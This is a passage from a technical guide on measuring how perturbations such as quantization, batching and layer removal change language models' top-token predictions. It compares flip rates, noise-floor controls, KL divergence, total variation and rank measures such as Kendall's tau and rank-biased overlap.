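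Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, proposes matching random perturbations to the real one by how much they disrupt the later computation instead of by length. Ferrara achieved this match in only one of eight models, overshot it in another, and used random directions of fixed length for the other six. If the experimenter adjusts the random noise until it flips as many tokens as the real perturbation, the flip rate can no longer distinguish the two, but the entry ranks or the final answers still can.

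Random noise can also have a systematic effect, so it is not a neutral baseline. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies models that grade text, one particular direction raised the model's score, while random directions of the same length lowered it in all 20 runs of one test. Part of the damage may come from pushing the network in directions it never uses. *Representational Curvature* therefore includes a stricter control, which draws random directions only from those along which the model's hidden states vary most.

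The same idea works for removed or repeated layers. The experimenter measures how far the change moves the hidden state at each position, then adds a random vector of that length at the same place in an otherwise intact run. If the random vectors produce similar flips, the comparison gives no evidence that removing or repeating that particular layer has a special effect.

### Keeping both runs on the same text

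Suppose the reference run writes "The answer is 12 because" and the perturbed run writes "The final answer is 12 because". If each word is one token, a position-by-position comparison finds mismatches at four of the first five positions. But the perturbation changed only one choice, the token after "The". After that token, the two runs have different preceding text, so even two unperturbed copies of the model would make different predictions.

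Teacher forcing avoids this problem by feeding both runs the same text, whatever tokens they would have chosen, and comparing their predictions at every position. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) used it to compare Qwen3-8B with a compressed copy at 5.7 bits per weight. The original model generated the responses, and the compressed copy received them as input. The two models' top tokens agreed at more than 96% of positions.

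The alternative is to let both runs generate freely and stop the comparison at the first divergence, since after that the runs are no longer continuing the same text. *Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026) compared ordinary greedy decoding with speculative decoding in FP16. Of 2,700 speculative generations of 100 tokens, 161 differed from the ordinary output, and the median first divergence was at token 38. A generation that diverges there can have 63 mismatched positions, but only the first is a flip with identical preceding text. Two thirds of the divergent generations later shared a run of eight tokens with the ordinary output, which a position-by-position count can miss if the run starts at a different position in each.

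The 161 cases were not independent. They included only 47 distinct points of divergence, in 45 prompts, because the outputs for a given prompt tended to diverge at the same place and to the same token whichever method supplied the guesses. Uncertainty estimates should therefore treat prompts, not tokens or repeated runs, as the independent units.

The share of texts that diverge also depends on their length, so the same behaviour can produce a flip rate below 1% per token and a divergence rate above 50%. In a test by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, a model answered 256 mathematics questions both one at a time and in batches of 32. The top token differed at 197 steps, or about 0.65% of tokens, given an average answer length of 119 tokens. If each token flipped independently at that rate, 1 − (1 − 0.0065)^119, or about 54%, of the answers would diverge. The measured share was 53.8%.

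The number of diverged texts means little without a token limit, because more texts diverge as generation continues. When Khan and R used speculative decoding with four guessed tokens per pass, 32% of texts had diverged by token 64 and 60% by token 128.

Teacher forcing is also much faster, because the model can process all positions of a known text in one pass. *PRISM* (2026) reports that scoring the reference answers to 256 mathematics problems took 8.9 seconds, while generating answers took 556.7 seconds. The generated answers were about twice as long, so teacher forcing was roughly 30 times faster per token.

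Processing a whole text at once changes the shape of the calculation, which changes the rounding. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) compressed passages into learned vectors from which a model could reproduce them. With one such vector, the model predicted every token correctly under teacher forcing but diverged from the passage under greedy generation. Keeping the length of each pass constant restored most of the lost tokens, whereas running the model in FP32 did not.

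Both models should therefore process the text in the same way. If the reference tokens come from step-by-step generation and the perturbed predictions from a single pass, some disagreements may come from the change in input shape rather than the perturbation. The comparison in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization* has this weakness. Running the original model over its own responses in a single pass would have shown how many disagreements occur without compression.

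The reference text also needs to be checked for repetition. Felicio discarded texts in which models had started repeating themselves, because flips were far rarer on such text for the same amount of divergence.

### Measuring the noise floor

The noise floor is the rate at which outputs change when nothing meaningful has been altered. Measuring it takes at least two controls. An identity control runs the reference twice under the same conditions to check whether the set-up is repeatable. A second control changes something that should not matter, such as the batch size or the padding (filler tokens that bring inputs to a common length).

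Khan and R's results for Qwen3-0.6B in BF16 show why a comparison needs more than one control. They compared greedily decoded texts of up to 128 tokens with texts from a reference that processed one token per pass.

| Change from the reference | Texts that differed | Median first divergence |
|---|---|---|
| None (repeat run) | 0 of 60 | – |
| Four guessed tokens checked per pass | 90 of 150 (60%) | Token 62 |
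| Padding to a multiple of 64 | 102 of 150 (68%) | Token 34 |
| Batch of four | 104 of 150 (69%) | Token 44 |

None of the 60 texts changed in the repeat run. That result alone would suggest a noise floor of zero, although it would also be compatible with a true rate of up to 6%. Most texts could differ between an unpadded reference and a padded, perturbed run even if the perturbation did nothing. The noise floor also depends on the prompts. On questions from two other benchmarks, checking four guessed tokens per pass changed 48 of 60 texts.

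Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's batching study measured the noise floor token by token. They ran each sequence alone twice, as an identity control, and then in batches of 32. The second solo run produced no flips, so all 62 flips in the 32,640 steps (0.19%) came from batching. Batching changed the gap between the top two tokens by at most 0.086, which is consistent with flips occurring only where that gap was below 0.05.

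The floor set by batching changed with the number format. In a separate test of the same model on one graphics processor, with the same number of steps, batching caused no flips in FP32, 45 in FP16 and 320 in BF16, or close to 1% of tokens in BF16. A 1% flip rate under a perturbation in BF16 is therefore not evidence of an effect beyond batching, even if an identity control gives zero flips.

The floor can also disappear at particular input sizes. In BF16, sequences of 512 tokens gave identical gaps at every batch size tested. At 384 tokens, a batch of 32 left the gaps unchanged, but batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap at about 54% of steps. At 256 tokens, all three batch sizes changed more than half of the gaps. Some input shapes share the same order of additions, so a control run at one sequence length doesn't establish the floor at another.

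BF16 values are coarsely spaced, so exact ties are common, and they add flips that depend more on the number format than on the model. In the models Felicio tested, between 0.15% and 6.21% of greedy steps had an exact tie for first place, with a median of 1.16%. Even a tiny disturbance can change which tied token the software selects. If disturbances are equally likely to put either token ahead, up to half of the ties may become flips.

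Calculating the logits in FP32 from the final hidden state onwards, in both runs, preserves small differences that BF16 rounding hides. Converting finished BF16 logits to FP32 doesn't recover these differences, because logits rounded to the same value stay equal. As with the flips between BF16 and FP16, calculating the logits in FP32 doesn't remove rounding errors from earlier layers.

### Can training lower the floor?

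Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to make flips rarer by training models to have larger margins. They added a penalty to the usual training objective:

penalty = max(0, m − margin).

The penalty depends on the margin between the two tokens the model ranks highest. It is zero once the margin reaches the target m and grows as the margin falls below m. An earlier version compared the correct token with its strongest competitor, which created new near-ties by pulling lower-ranked correct tokens up towards the leader.

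The experiment compared decoding prompts one at a time with decoding them in batches of 32. It used two versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct fine-tuned on mathematics problems, one with the penalty, using a target of 1.5, and one without it.

| Measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | With margin penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Flips in about 30,000 steps | 197 | 128 |
| Answers that diverged | 53.8% | 38.1% |
| Median margin at the remaining flips | 0.125 | 0.125 |
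| Largest margin at a flip | 0.500 | 0.625 |
| Correct answers | 35.9% | 33.1% |

The penalty removed about a third of the flips, but flips could still happen at margins as large as before. Training made the model come close to a tie less often but didn't change the hardware's rounding. A safeguard that recomputes low-margin steps would therefore need the same threshold as before. The penalty also didn't help on programming problems, where the model diverged slightly more often.

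The loss of 2.9 percentage points in accuracy matters when comparing models by flip rate, because a model can become more repeatable and less accurate at the same time. Ordinary fine-tuning can also change the noise floor. In an earlier test without any penalty, it reduced flips by 22%, probably because the model became more confident on familiar text. Each model in a comparison therefore needs its own noise floor.

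### A checklist

1. Record what the perturbation changes, at which layers and positions, and how strong it is relative to the model's own hidden states. Test several strengths, and use several random copies for weight noise.
2. Run the modified code with the perturbation set to zero. The logits should match the reference exactly. Khan and R made a similar check when they rebuilt the stored attention data, and found a largest difference of 0.0 across 42 prompts.
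3. Add random disturbances of equal length at the same places, with several draws for each prompt. If they do much less damage than the real perturbation, add a second set that matches it on overall change in the probabilities.
4. Feed both runs the same text, with the same sequence length, batch size, padding and method of processing.
5. If the runs generate freely, compare them only up to the first divergence, and report the token limit.
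6. Repeat the reference run unchanged, then repeat it with a different batch size or padding. Use the same prompts and number format as in the main test.
7. Calculate the logits in FP32 and report how many exact ties remain.
8. Save the margin and the highest-ranked tokens at every position, not just whether the top token changed.
9. Calculate uncertainty across prompts, and compare conditions on the same prompts.
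10. Report the flip rate beside the noise floor and the random control.

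## Counting flips and relating them to distances between distributions

The flip rate is the share of compared positions at which the top token changes. Someone who can run both models can count the flips directly. But published reports on compressed models often give only a distance between the two models' probabilities, so readers have to work out how many flips that distance implies.

### Total variation and KL divergence

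At one position, let p(v) be the probability of token v in the reference run and q(v) its probability in the perturbed run. Two common distances are

total variation = ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)|

KL divergence = Σ p(v) ln(p(v) / q(v)).

Averaging either one over all positions gives its value for a text.

Total variation lies between 0 and 1. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the smallest share of probability that must move between tokens to turn one distribution into the other. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. A single token can dominate it if that token is plausible in the reference run but has almost no probability in the perturbed run.

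For the three perturbations in the five-token example, the distances are:

| Change to the logits | Largest gain on A | Total variation | KL divergence | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A −0.2, B +0.1 | 0.3 | 0.068 | 0.0097 | No |
| A −0.4, B +0.3 | 0.7 | 0.155 | 0.052 | Yes, to B |
| A −0.5, D +2.8 | 3.3 | 0.355 | 0.398 | Yes, to D |

KL can never be negative, but when two distributions differ only slightly, rounding errors can make software report negative values. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) compared the standard KL function in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, with a 64-bit calculation. For two models with nearly lossless 8-bit compression, the function in FP16 understated the mean KL by 19.0% and 4.4% and returned negative values for 30.2% and 12.3% of tokens. A function that worked directly from the logits matched the 64-bit result,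 after rounding, on every token.

### Flips as a measure of compression damage

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, proposed flips as a way to judge compressed language models. They tested six quantization methods on seven tasks. Accuracy changed by no more than about 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

They count a flip when a whole answer changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They left out changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have raised the count by 43% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Their percentages therefore can't be compared with the share of positions where the top token changes.

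These flips barely changed accuracy because gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Wrong answers tend to have smaller margins and so change more easily, which helps offset the fact that right answers usually outnumber them and that a wrong answer may still be wrong after it changes. For Llama-2-70B on MMLU, the average probability gap between the top two options was 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of the model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

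Dutta and colleagues argue that perplexity can hide changes in the same way, because it averages the log-probabilities of the correct tokens, so increases at some positions offset decreases at others. They recommend reporting KL and flips alongside accuracy and perplexity, and found a rank correlation of 0.981 between KL and flips on MMLU. Copies with a larger KL therefore tended to have more flips, but a rank correlation does not show how many flips a particular KL implies.

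### Why flips grow as the square root of KL

Suppose a perturbation shifts the logits slightly, and we double every shift. The gap between the top two tokens moves twice as far, so about twice as many positions have a margin small enough to flip. KL becomes about four times as large, because it has its minimum, zero, where the distributions match, and near a minimum a smooth function grows with the square of the distance. For small shifts, KL is about half the variance of the logit shifts, with each token weighted by its reference probability.

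If flips grow in proportion to the size of the disturbance and KL grows with its square, flips grow with the square root of KL. The example shows the same pattern. The perturbation that swaps A and B changes the gap between them by 0.7, which is 2.3 times as much as the milder perturbation does. Total variation is also 2.3 times as large, while KL is 5.4 times as large, close to the square of 2.3.

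The number of flips also depends on how many positions are near a tie. Let ρ be the share of positions per nat of margin, measured close to zero. Then

flip rate ≈ ρ × (average size of the change in the gap) / 2.

The division by two assumes that half of shifts go towards a tie, since only those can cause a flip. If 10% of positions had margins spread evenly between 0 and 1 nat, ρ would be 0.1, and an average change of 0.2 nats would flip about 1% of positions. Felicio checked the assumption in 372 perturbed copies. At positions with small margins, a median of 50.4% of shifts reduced the margin.

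*Perplexity*, a documentation page for llama.cpp, a program that runs compressed models, gives independent measurements of KL and the share of matching top tokens for two older models on Wikipedia text. Subtracting that share from 100% gives the flip rate.

| Compression | Llama 2 7B: KL | Llama 2 7B: flips | Llama 3 8B: KL | Llama 3 8B: flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 0.0004 | 1.2% | 0.0014 | 2.3% |
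| 6-bit | 0.0021 | 2.5% | 0.0055 | 4.0% |
| 4-bit | 0.0127 | 5.3% | 0.0313 | 8.1% |
| 2-bit | 0.1089 | 14.4% | 0.4451 | 28.9% |

From 6-bit to 2-bit compression, the KL of Llama 3 8B grew 82-fold and its flip rate grew 7.3-fold. If flips grew as the square root of KL, they would have increased ninefold, so the rule is roughly right but somewhat overestimates the growth here. The 8-bit figures are less reliable because llama.cpp rounds the reference logits when it stores them, so even the uncompressed model had a KL of 0.0006 from its own stored output.

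### 802 perturbed copies of 19 models

Felicio measured how well a single conversion from distance to flips works across nine families of perturbation, using 19 models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. The perturbations were simple rounding of the weights, two more careful rounding methods (GPTQ and AWQ), three methods that set some weights to zero (magnitude pruning, SparseGPT and Wanda), compression of the attention cache, removal of layers, and random weight noise.

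The five bodies of text were school mathematics problems, English exam questions, a mixture of mathematics problems and exam questions machine-translated into Portuguese, model-written continuations of Wikipedia passages, and the real continuations. All comparisons used teacher forcing. Copies of one model tested on one text share the same margins, so Felicio treated the 54 combinations of model and text as the independent units rather than the 802 copies.

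Within a single combination, the square-root rule worked well. Flips grew as a power of KL, and the average exponent ranged from 0.478 on real Wikipedia text to 0.529 on mathematics, close to the 0.5 of an exact square root. The family of perturbation hardly mattered. When Felicio fitted the curve without one family and used it to predict that family's flips, the average error was at most 5.5%. The error was largest for layer removal, which caused slightly fewer flips than the curve predicted from its KL.

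Across models and texts, the number of flips for a given KL varied fourfold. The ratio of the flip rate to the square root of KL ranged from 0.130 to 0.565. A KL of 0.04, whose square root is 0.2, could therefore mean that anywhere from 2.6% to 11.3% of top tokens changed. Changing only the text changed this ratio by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6.

The ratio of flip rate to total variation was far more consistent, with a median of 1.05 and 95% of the copies between 0.89 and 1.29. A total variation of 0.04 therefore usually means a flip rate between 3.6% and 5.2%, and this estimate doesn't require fitting a constant to the model or text.

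The difference matters when someone compares two published results. Felicio took pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and checked whether the copy with the smaller distance also had the lower flip rate. For two copies of the same model on the same text, KL gave the wrong order in 0.2% of pairs. When both the model and the text could differ, KL gave the wrong order in 10.8% of pairs and total variation did so in 1.3%.

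### How averaging distorts KL

The number of flips for a given mean KL varies mainly because KL is averaged over positions, while flips depend on the square root of KL at each position. Suppose a perturbation causes a KL of 0.01 at every one of 100 positions in a text. The mean KL is 0.01 and the mean square root is 0.1. In a second text, ten positions have a KL of 0.1 and the other 90 have none. The mean KL is still 0.01, but the mean square root is only about 0.03. If flips at each position are proportional to the square root of KL there, the second text will have about a third as many flips as the first.

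Felicio measures this effect with the Jensen factor, which is the average of the square roots of the KL at each position divided by the square root of the average KL. The factor is 1 when every position has the same KL and falls as a few positions account for more of the total. It was 0.38 on mathematics problems, where models are nearly certain of most tokens, and 0.75 on real Wikipedia text, where uncertainty is more evenly spread. Differences in this factor explained 70% of the variation in the conversion from KL to flips.

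Total variation avoids the problem because it grows in proportion to a small disturbance at each position, so its average needs no square root. Taking the square root of KL at each position before averaging would also work, but reports rarely give KL for each position.

### Why total variation is close to the flip rate

A simple case shows where a ratio of one could come from. Suppose that only two tokens compete at each position, and that margins are spread evenly over the first several nats with density ρ. If the margin is g, the leader's probability is

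P = 1 / (1 + exp(−g)).

A small change in the margin changes P by P(1 − P) times that change. With only two tokens, this is also the total variation. The mean total variation is therefore ρ times the average size of the change, times the area under P(1 − P) as g runs from zero upwards. Since P(1 − P) is the rate at which P rises with g, that area is the total rise in P, from ½ at a tie to 1 at a very large margin. The area is ½, so

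mean total variation ≈ ρ × (average size of the change in the gap) / 2,

which is the same as the estimate of the flip rate. Flips occur only at positions very close to a tie, while total variation also accumulates at positions further away, but the two averages come out equal.

Real models depart from this case in two ways. Small margins are more common than large ones, which raises the number of flips per unit of total variation. Tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which lowers that number. Both effects are stronger on texts where the model is less certain, so they largely offset each other. In Felicio's data, the effect of the margins alone would have multiplied the ratio by between 1.04 and 4.48, but the two effects together multiplied it by only 0.84 to 1.51.

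Felicio also tested an isotropic-noise model, in which every token's logit receives independent random noise of the same size. As the noise becomes very small, the ratio provably approaches a value that depends only on the reference model's probabilities. This limiting value was too high by a median of 9%. Simulating noise large enough to match each copy's KL reduced the median error to 3.2%. At the same KL, the noise produced 11% more total variation and 14% more flips than real compression, but these excesses mostly cancelled out in the ratio.

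The isotropic model explains why common compression methods give a ratio near one, but it doesn't guarantee that other perturbations will. A method that pushes the logits in a systematic direction could give a different ratio.

### The least total variation that a flip requires

If any perturbation changes the top token at a position, the total variation there is at least half the probability margin. The margin is the probability of the original top token minus that of the runner-up.

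To prove it, let a be the original top token and b the new one. Since b finishes on top, q(b) is at least q(a). The runner-up's probability is at least p(b), so the probability margin is at most p(a) − p(b). Because q(b) − q(a) is not negative, adding it can only make the right-hand side larger:

probability margin ≤ p(a) − p(b) ≤ [p(a) − q(a)] + [q(b) − p(b)].

The term p(a) − q(a) is the amount of probability that token a loses, which cannot exceed the total lost by all tokens. Similarly, q(b) − p(b) is the amount that token b gains, which cannot exceed the total gained. Both totals equal the total variation distance, because probability lost by some tokens must go to others. The margin is therefore at most twice the total variation distance.

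In the example, A has a probability of about 0.568 and B about 0.312, so the probability margin is 0.256 and a flip requires a total variation of at least 0.128. When A's logit falls by 0.4 and B's rises by 0.3, the total variation is 0.155 and the top token changes. When A's logit falls by 0.2 and B's rises by 0.1, the total variation is 0.068, which is too small for a flip.

A total variation large enough to allow a flip doesn't guarantee one. Dividing all five logits by four keeps their order but moves probability to the lower-ranked tokens, giving a total variation of 0.31, twice the value for the swap of A and B.

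For a whole text, the lemma gives an upper limit on flips. For any threshold h,

flip rate ≤ (share of positions with a probability margin below h) + 2 × (mean total variation) / h.

With a mean total variation of 0.02 and h = 0.2, the second term alone is 20%, whereas the usual ratio gives a flip rate of about 2%. Felicio found that the lemma held at all 2.76 million flips in the test, but flip rates typically reached only 16% of this limit. The lemma is therefore useful for ruling out a flip at a particular position, but too loose to estimate how many will occur in a text.

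### Flips to a token below second place

The square-root argument considers only the top two tokens, but as the disturbance grows, the new top token more often comes from below second place. In the 42 combinations that Felicio analysed with logits in FP32, the top two tokens swapped places in a median of 92% of flips when KL was below 0.05, and 87% when KL up to 0.25 was included.

Flips to a third token grew faster than the square root of KL in all 42 combinations. Swaps between the top two tokens grew more slowly than the square root in 38 of them, because stronger disturbances also overturn larger margins, which are less common. These two tendencies roughly cancel, which helps explain why the total number of flips grows roughly as the square root of KL.

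The rule starts to fail at a KL of about 0.25 nats. Above 1 nat, copies had about 1.21 times as many flips as the square-root rule predicts from their flips at low KL. Simple rounding to 5–8 bits per weight keeps the KL below 0.25 nats. Most 4-bit models also stay below that level, but some reach 0.75 nats.

### Predictions made before the data

Felicio wrote down five predictions about a new text, consisting of Python programs, before generating it. The test reused eight models from the main study.

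| Prediction for Python programs | Models in which it held |
|---|---|
| Flips grow as KL to a power between 0.459 and 0.578 | 8 of 8 |
| Median flips per unit of total variation between 0.76 and 1.29 | 8 of 8 |
| Average total variation divided by average square root of KL between 0.44 and 0.51 | 4 of 8 |
| Jensen factor predicts the conversion from KL to within 15% | 3 of 8 |
| Every family of perturbation within 5.5% of the shared KL curve | 0 of 8 |

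The range for total variation was wide enough to make success fairly easy. The measured ratios are better evidence, since all eight lay between 0.98 and 1.05. The test of the families was unusually strict, and only 38% of the original combinations would have passed it. Even so, KL did poorly on code, where the families' median deviation from the shared curve was 7.5% and the largest was 43%. The median was 2.7% when total variation was used instead of KL.

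A further test used three models from outside the study, four kinds of text, and compressed models running on the software people use to serve them. The ratio of flips to total variation stayed between 0.89 and 1.29 for 37 of 38 compressed models. On code, however, the median ratio fell to 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.987 for Granite, both below the registered minimum of 0.99.

Felicio also predicted each model's flips on one text from its results on another. Predictions based on total variation had median errors of 9.5% to 15.6%, compared with 34% to 53% for those based on KL, but the error for Mistral-Nemo exceeded the registered target of 10%. The tests give no evidence about 8-bit floating-point (FP8) formats, because 10 of the 12 FP8 runs produced invalid numbers.

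### When total variation and flips come apart

Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, tested the ratio on a different kind of model, the 421-million-parameter Laya. It reads a text, a question and several named options, and gives each option a probability in a single pass. Khan and Tiwari counted flips on synthetic questions similar to Laya's training data and on public exam questions unlike that data. The table gives the median number of flips per unit of total variation.

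| Change to the model | Familiar questions | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer bits per weight | 0.92 | 1.83 |
| Deleted layers | 0.07 | 0.59 |

On familiar questions, rounding the weights gave nearly the same ratio as in Felicio's study. Deleting layers caused far fewer flips than expected from the total variation, because it made the model much less confident without changing most of its choices. Removing seven layers lowered the average probability of the top option from 92% to 35%. This resembles dividing all the logits by the same number, which moves a lot of probability but preserves the order. The layer-deleted copies in Felicio's study stayed close to the shared KL curve, so the effect must depend on the model as well as on the type of damage.

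On the exam questions, rounding caused almost twice as many flips as total variation suggests. Khan and Tiwari had expected a ratio below 0.6. They think the high ratio comes from small margins, but they didn't test this separately. The margin was below 1 nat on 59% of these questions, compared with 4% of the familiar ones. Another possible reason is that the model chooses among only four options. In a language model, shifts in probability among thousands of lower-ranked tokens add to total variation and offset the effect of small margins.

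The ratio also fails if the two numbers measure different things. Qamar and colleagues report that a 4-bit version of Teuken-7B had a total variation of 0.56 but only 4.84% flips on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. The total variation covers all possible next tokens after the prompt. The flips are answers that changed between right and wrong, and the model chooses each answer by scoring complete candidate solutions. Most of the shift in probability may have been between tokens that had little effect on that choice.

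### Does disagreement level off near 40%?

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) proposes the hypothesis that there is a ceiling on flips. It is based on two similar flip rates, about 40% for an 8-bit attention cache in Qwen3-14B (with a KL of 7.61 nats) and 42.8% for 4-bit weights in Qwen3-32B (with a KL of 6.86 nats). Verma describes this evidence as a "two-point coincidence".

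The 42.8% comes from 137 of only 320 tokens. Even if those tokens were independent, the true rate could plausibly lie between 37% and 48%. The compressed model used FP16 and the reference used BF16, so some of the disagreement may come from rounding.

If k tokens could win at a position, very strong random noise leaves the original token on top only 1/k of the time, so the flip rate approaches 1 − 1/k. That limit is 50% for two tokens, 90% for ten, and almost 100% for a whole vocabulary. Verma reasons that contested tokens flip about half the time once the shifts are as large as the typical margin, which would be true if only two tokens could win.

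The measurements also point to a higher limit. Felicio's 2-bit models, which flipped 94% to 100% of top tokens, had a KL of 8 to 18 nats, and the lower end of that range is close to Verma's figures. Khan and Tiwari found that crude 4-bit rounding, with one scale for each weight matrix, changed 67% to 75% of decisions in five versions of their model, even though the model had only a few options to choose from.

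Verma proposes comparing the distribution of margins with the distribution of logit shifts, but has not yet done so. The comparison could explain why these two perturbations gave similar flip rates. Evidence for a general ceiling would also require the flip rate to stay near 40% as the same perturbation became stronger.

### Which number to report

| Purpose | What to report |
|---|---|
| Reproduce outputs exactly, reuse stored outputs or test a new version | Flip rate on the relevant prompts, with the noise floor |
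| Compare results from different models or texts | Total variation, separately for each text |
| Rank compression methods on one model and one text | KL, with total variation to show the scale |
| Detect a change in confidence that leaves most choices intact | Flip rate and total variation |
| Judge the quality of answers | Scores on the task itself |

When both models can run on the task, counting flips takes no more computation than calculating a distance, and it directly measures how often the answer changes. Total variation is most useful when a reader is interpreting someone else's result, or when the model samples its output. In speculative decoding with sampling, the probability that the main model accepts a guessed token is exactly 1 minus the total variation between the two models' distributions. Felicio found that total variation also predicted acceptance under greedy decoding,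 with average errors of 1.1% to 2.4% in a working system. Predictions from KL were off by 2.5% to 5.1% on mathematics and by about 18% to 22% on code.

None of these distances reliably identifies the best of several lightly compressed models. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) compared 28 compressed versions of one model and 41 of another. Across each full set, versions with a larger KL tended to score worse on benchmarks, with rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86. Among the versions closest to the original, the correlations were only 0.00 and −0.24, and the share of matching top tokens predicted scores no better. KL still indicated how many answers had changed between right and wrong, but gave little indication of whether the changes were improvements.

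A reader who has only a published KL can estimate the flip rate by calibrating on the same model and text. To do this, they perturb a copy of the model, measure its KL and flip rate, and multiply that flip rate by the square root of the ratio of the published KL to the measured one. If the perturbed copy has a KL of 0.01 and a flip rate of 3%, a published KL of 0.04 suggests a flip rate of about 6%. In Felicio's main study, calibrating with random weight noise alone predicted the flips from other perturbations with a median error of 2.5%. The estimate is less reliable on code, and it doesn't apply to KL values much above 0.25 nats.

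## Measuring how the ranking below the top token changes

In the five-token example, the flip rate counts the swap of A and B and the rise of D as one flip each, although the rise of D changes the ranking far more. Total variation is higher for the rise of D, but it doesn't show which tokens moved. Rank statistics show this by comparing the order of the tokens in the two runs at the same position of the same text.

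### Following individual tokens

Let r(v) be the rank of token v in the reference run, meaning 1 plus the number of tokens with a higher logit, and let r′(v) be its rank in the perturbed run. The entry rank of a new top token b is r(b). Tokens with equal logits share a rank, so a flip between two tokens that tied for first in the reference run has an entry rank of 1. These flips are worth reporting separately because BF16 rounding produces many exact ties.

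The rank shift of a former leader is r′(v) − r(v). When A and B swap, one falls a place and the other rises a place, so their signed shifts cancel. The average absolute shift over the former top three is then 0.67. When D takes the top rank, A, B and C each fall one place and the average is 1. This average omits D, the only token that moved far. Aviss calculated it for the former top five, but only for tokens that stayed in the top 100, which excludes the largest falls.

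The old winner's loss of log-probability is

ln p(a) − ln q(a),

where a is the old winner, p its probability in the reference run and q its probability in the perturbed run. A loses 0.32 nats in the swap with B and 0.69 nats in the rise of D, which means that its probability halves. Most of the difference comes from D's gain in probability, not from the fall in A's own logit.

This measure also detects changes that leave the order intact. For example, lowering A by 0.2 and raising B by 0.1 reduces A's log probability by 0.13 nats without a flip. However, the loss depends on how confident the model was at the start. After a flip, the old top token has a probability of at most 0.5, so a token that started at 0.99 must have lost at least 0.68 nats, while one that started at 0.4 may have lost nothing. Losses are therefore comparable only between positions with similar starting probabilities.

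### Comparing whole lists

Let T be the set of the k highest-ranked tokens in the reference run and T′ the same set in the perturbed run. Then

top-k overlap = |T ∩ T′| / k

top-k replacement = k − |T ∩ T′|.

The swap leaves A, B and C in the top three, so the top-3 overlap is complete and no token is replaced. The rise of D pushes out C, so the overlap is two thirds and one token is replaced. Overlap ignores the order within the list. Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003) point out in *Comparing Top k Lists* that two top-ten lists in exactly opposite order would look very close by this measure.

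Kendall's tau, which the statistician Maurice Kendall introduced in 1938, measures order. If K is the number of pairs of tokens that change order and n is the number of tokens,

tau = 1 − 4K / (n(n − 1)).

Kendall's tau compares two rankings by checking whether each pair of tokens keeps its order. It equals 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Five tokens form ten pairs. Swapping two adjacent tokens reverses one pair, which gives a tau of 0.8. Moving one token up past three others reverses three pairs, which gives a tau of 0.4.

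Tau gives every pair the same weight. If D and E traded logits, tau would also be 0.8, even though the two tokens together have less than 4% of the probability. The problem is much worse in a real vocabulary, where a hundred thousand tokens form about five billion pairs and only 4,950 of those lie within the top 100. Tau over the whole vocabulary therefore depends almost entirely on the order of tokens that the model would never emit. Kumar and Vassilvitskii, in *Generalized Distances between Rankings*, make the same objection for search results and add weights so that changes near the top, or to more relevant items, count more.

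Restricting tau to the top k creates another problem, because the two lists may contain different tokens. Fagin and his co-authors solve this by treating a token that is missing from a list as ranked below everything on it. Each pair of tokens adds 1 to the distance if the lists imply opposite orders and 0 if they imply the same order. The order is unknown only when both tokens appear on one list and neither appears on the other, and such a pair adds a fixed penalty between 0 and 1, with ½ as the neutral choice. When D rises to the top, the top-three lists A, B, C and D, A, B are 3 apart, the same number of reversals as in the full ranking. If D and E had instead replaced B and C, the distance would be 5, with 4 from reversals and ½ each from the pairs B–C and D–E.

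Rank-biased overlap (RBO) gives more weight to the top. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, designed it for lists that are incomplete or share only some of their members. If A(d) is the top-d overlap,

RBO = (1 − b) Σ b^(d−1) A(d), for d = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The persistence b, usually written p, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly the weights fall with depth. The first k depths carry 1 − b^k of the total weight. With b = 0.5, the first three depths carry 87.5%, and with b = 0.9, the first ten carry only 65%. If the lists stop at some depth, Webber et al. give lower and upper bounds for the full score and an extrapolated value between them.

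The table gives all these measures for the swap of A and B, the rise of D, and a trade of logits between D and E. RBO is calculated assuming that the lists agree at every depth beyond the fifth.

| Measure | A and B swap | D rises to first | D and E trade logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry rank | 2 | 4 | No flip |
| Top-3 overlap | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Top-3 replacement | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average absolute shift of the former top three | 0.67 | 1 | 0 |
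| Log-probability lost by A | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| RBO, b = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| RBO, b = 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) distinguishes a swap of the top two tokens from a swap of the bottom two, while Kendall's tau gives both the same score. But RBO values are hard to interpret without the parameter b, which sets how much weight the top ranks get. Swapping the top two tokens gives an RBO of 0.50 when b is 0.5 and 0.90 when b is 0.9.

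### Noise in the lower ranks

Tokens far down the ranking have tiny, closely spaced probabilities. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that, for the first token of the answer in nine combinations of model and dataset, the top-ranked token was between a thousand and ten million times as probable as the 20th. If probability falls as a power of rank, at the slowest rate in that range, the log-probabilities of the first two ranks differ by 1.6 nats, but those of ranks 50 and 51 differ by only 0.05 nats. BF16 logits between 8 and 16 are spaced 0.0625 apart, so many tokens at that depth would be exactly tied. Rounding alone can then move a token several places, so a large rank shift there is hard to interpret unless the token's probability also changed noticeably.

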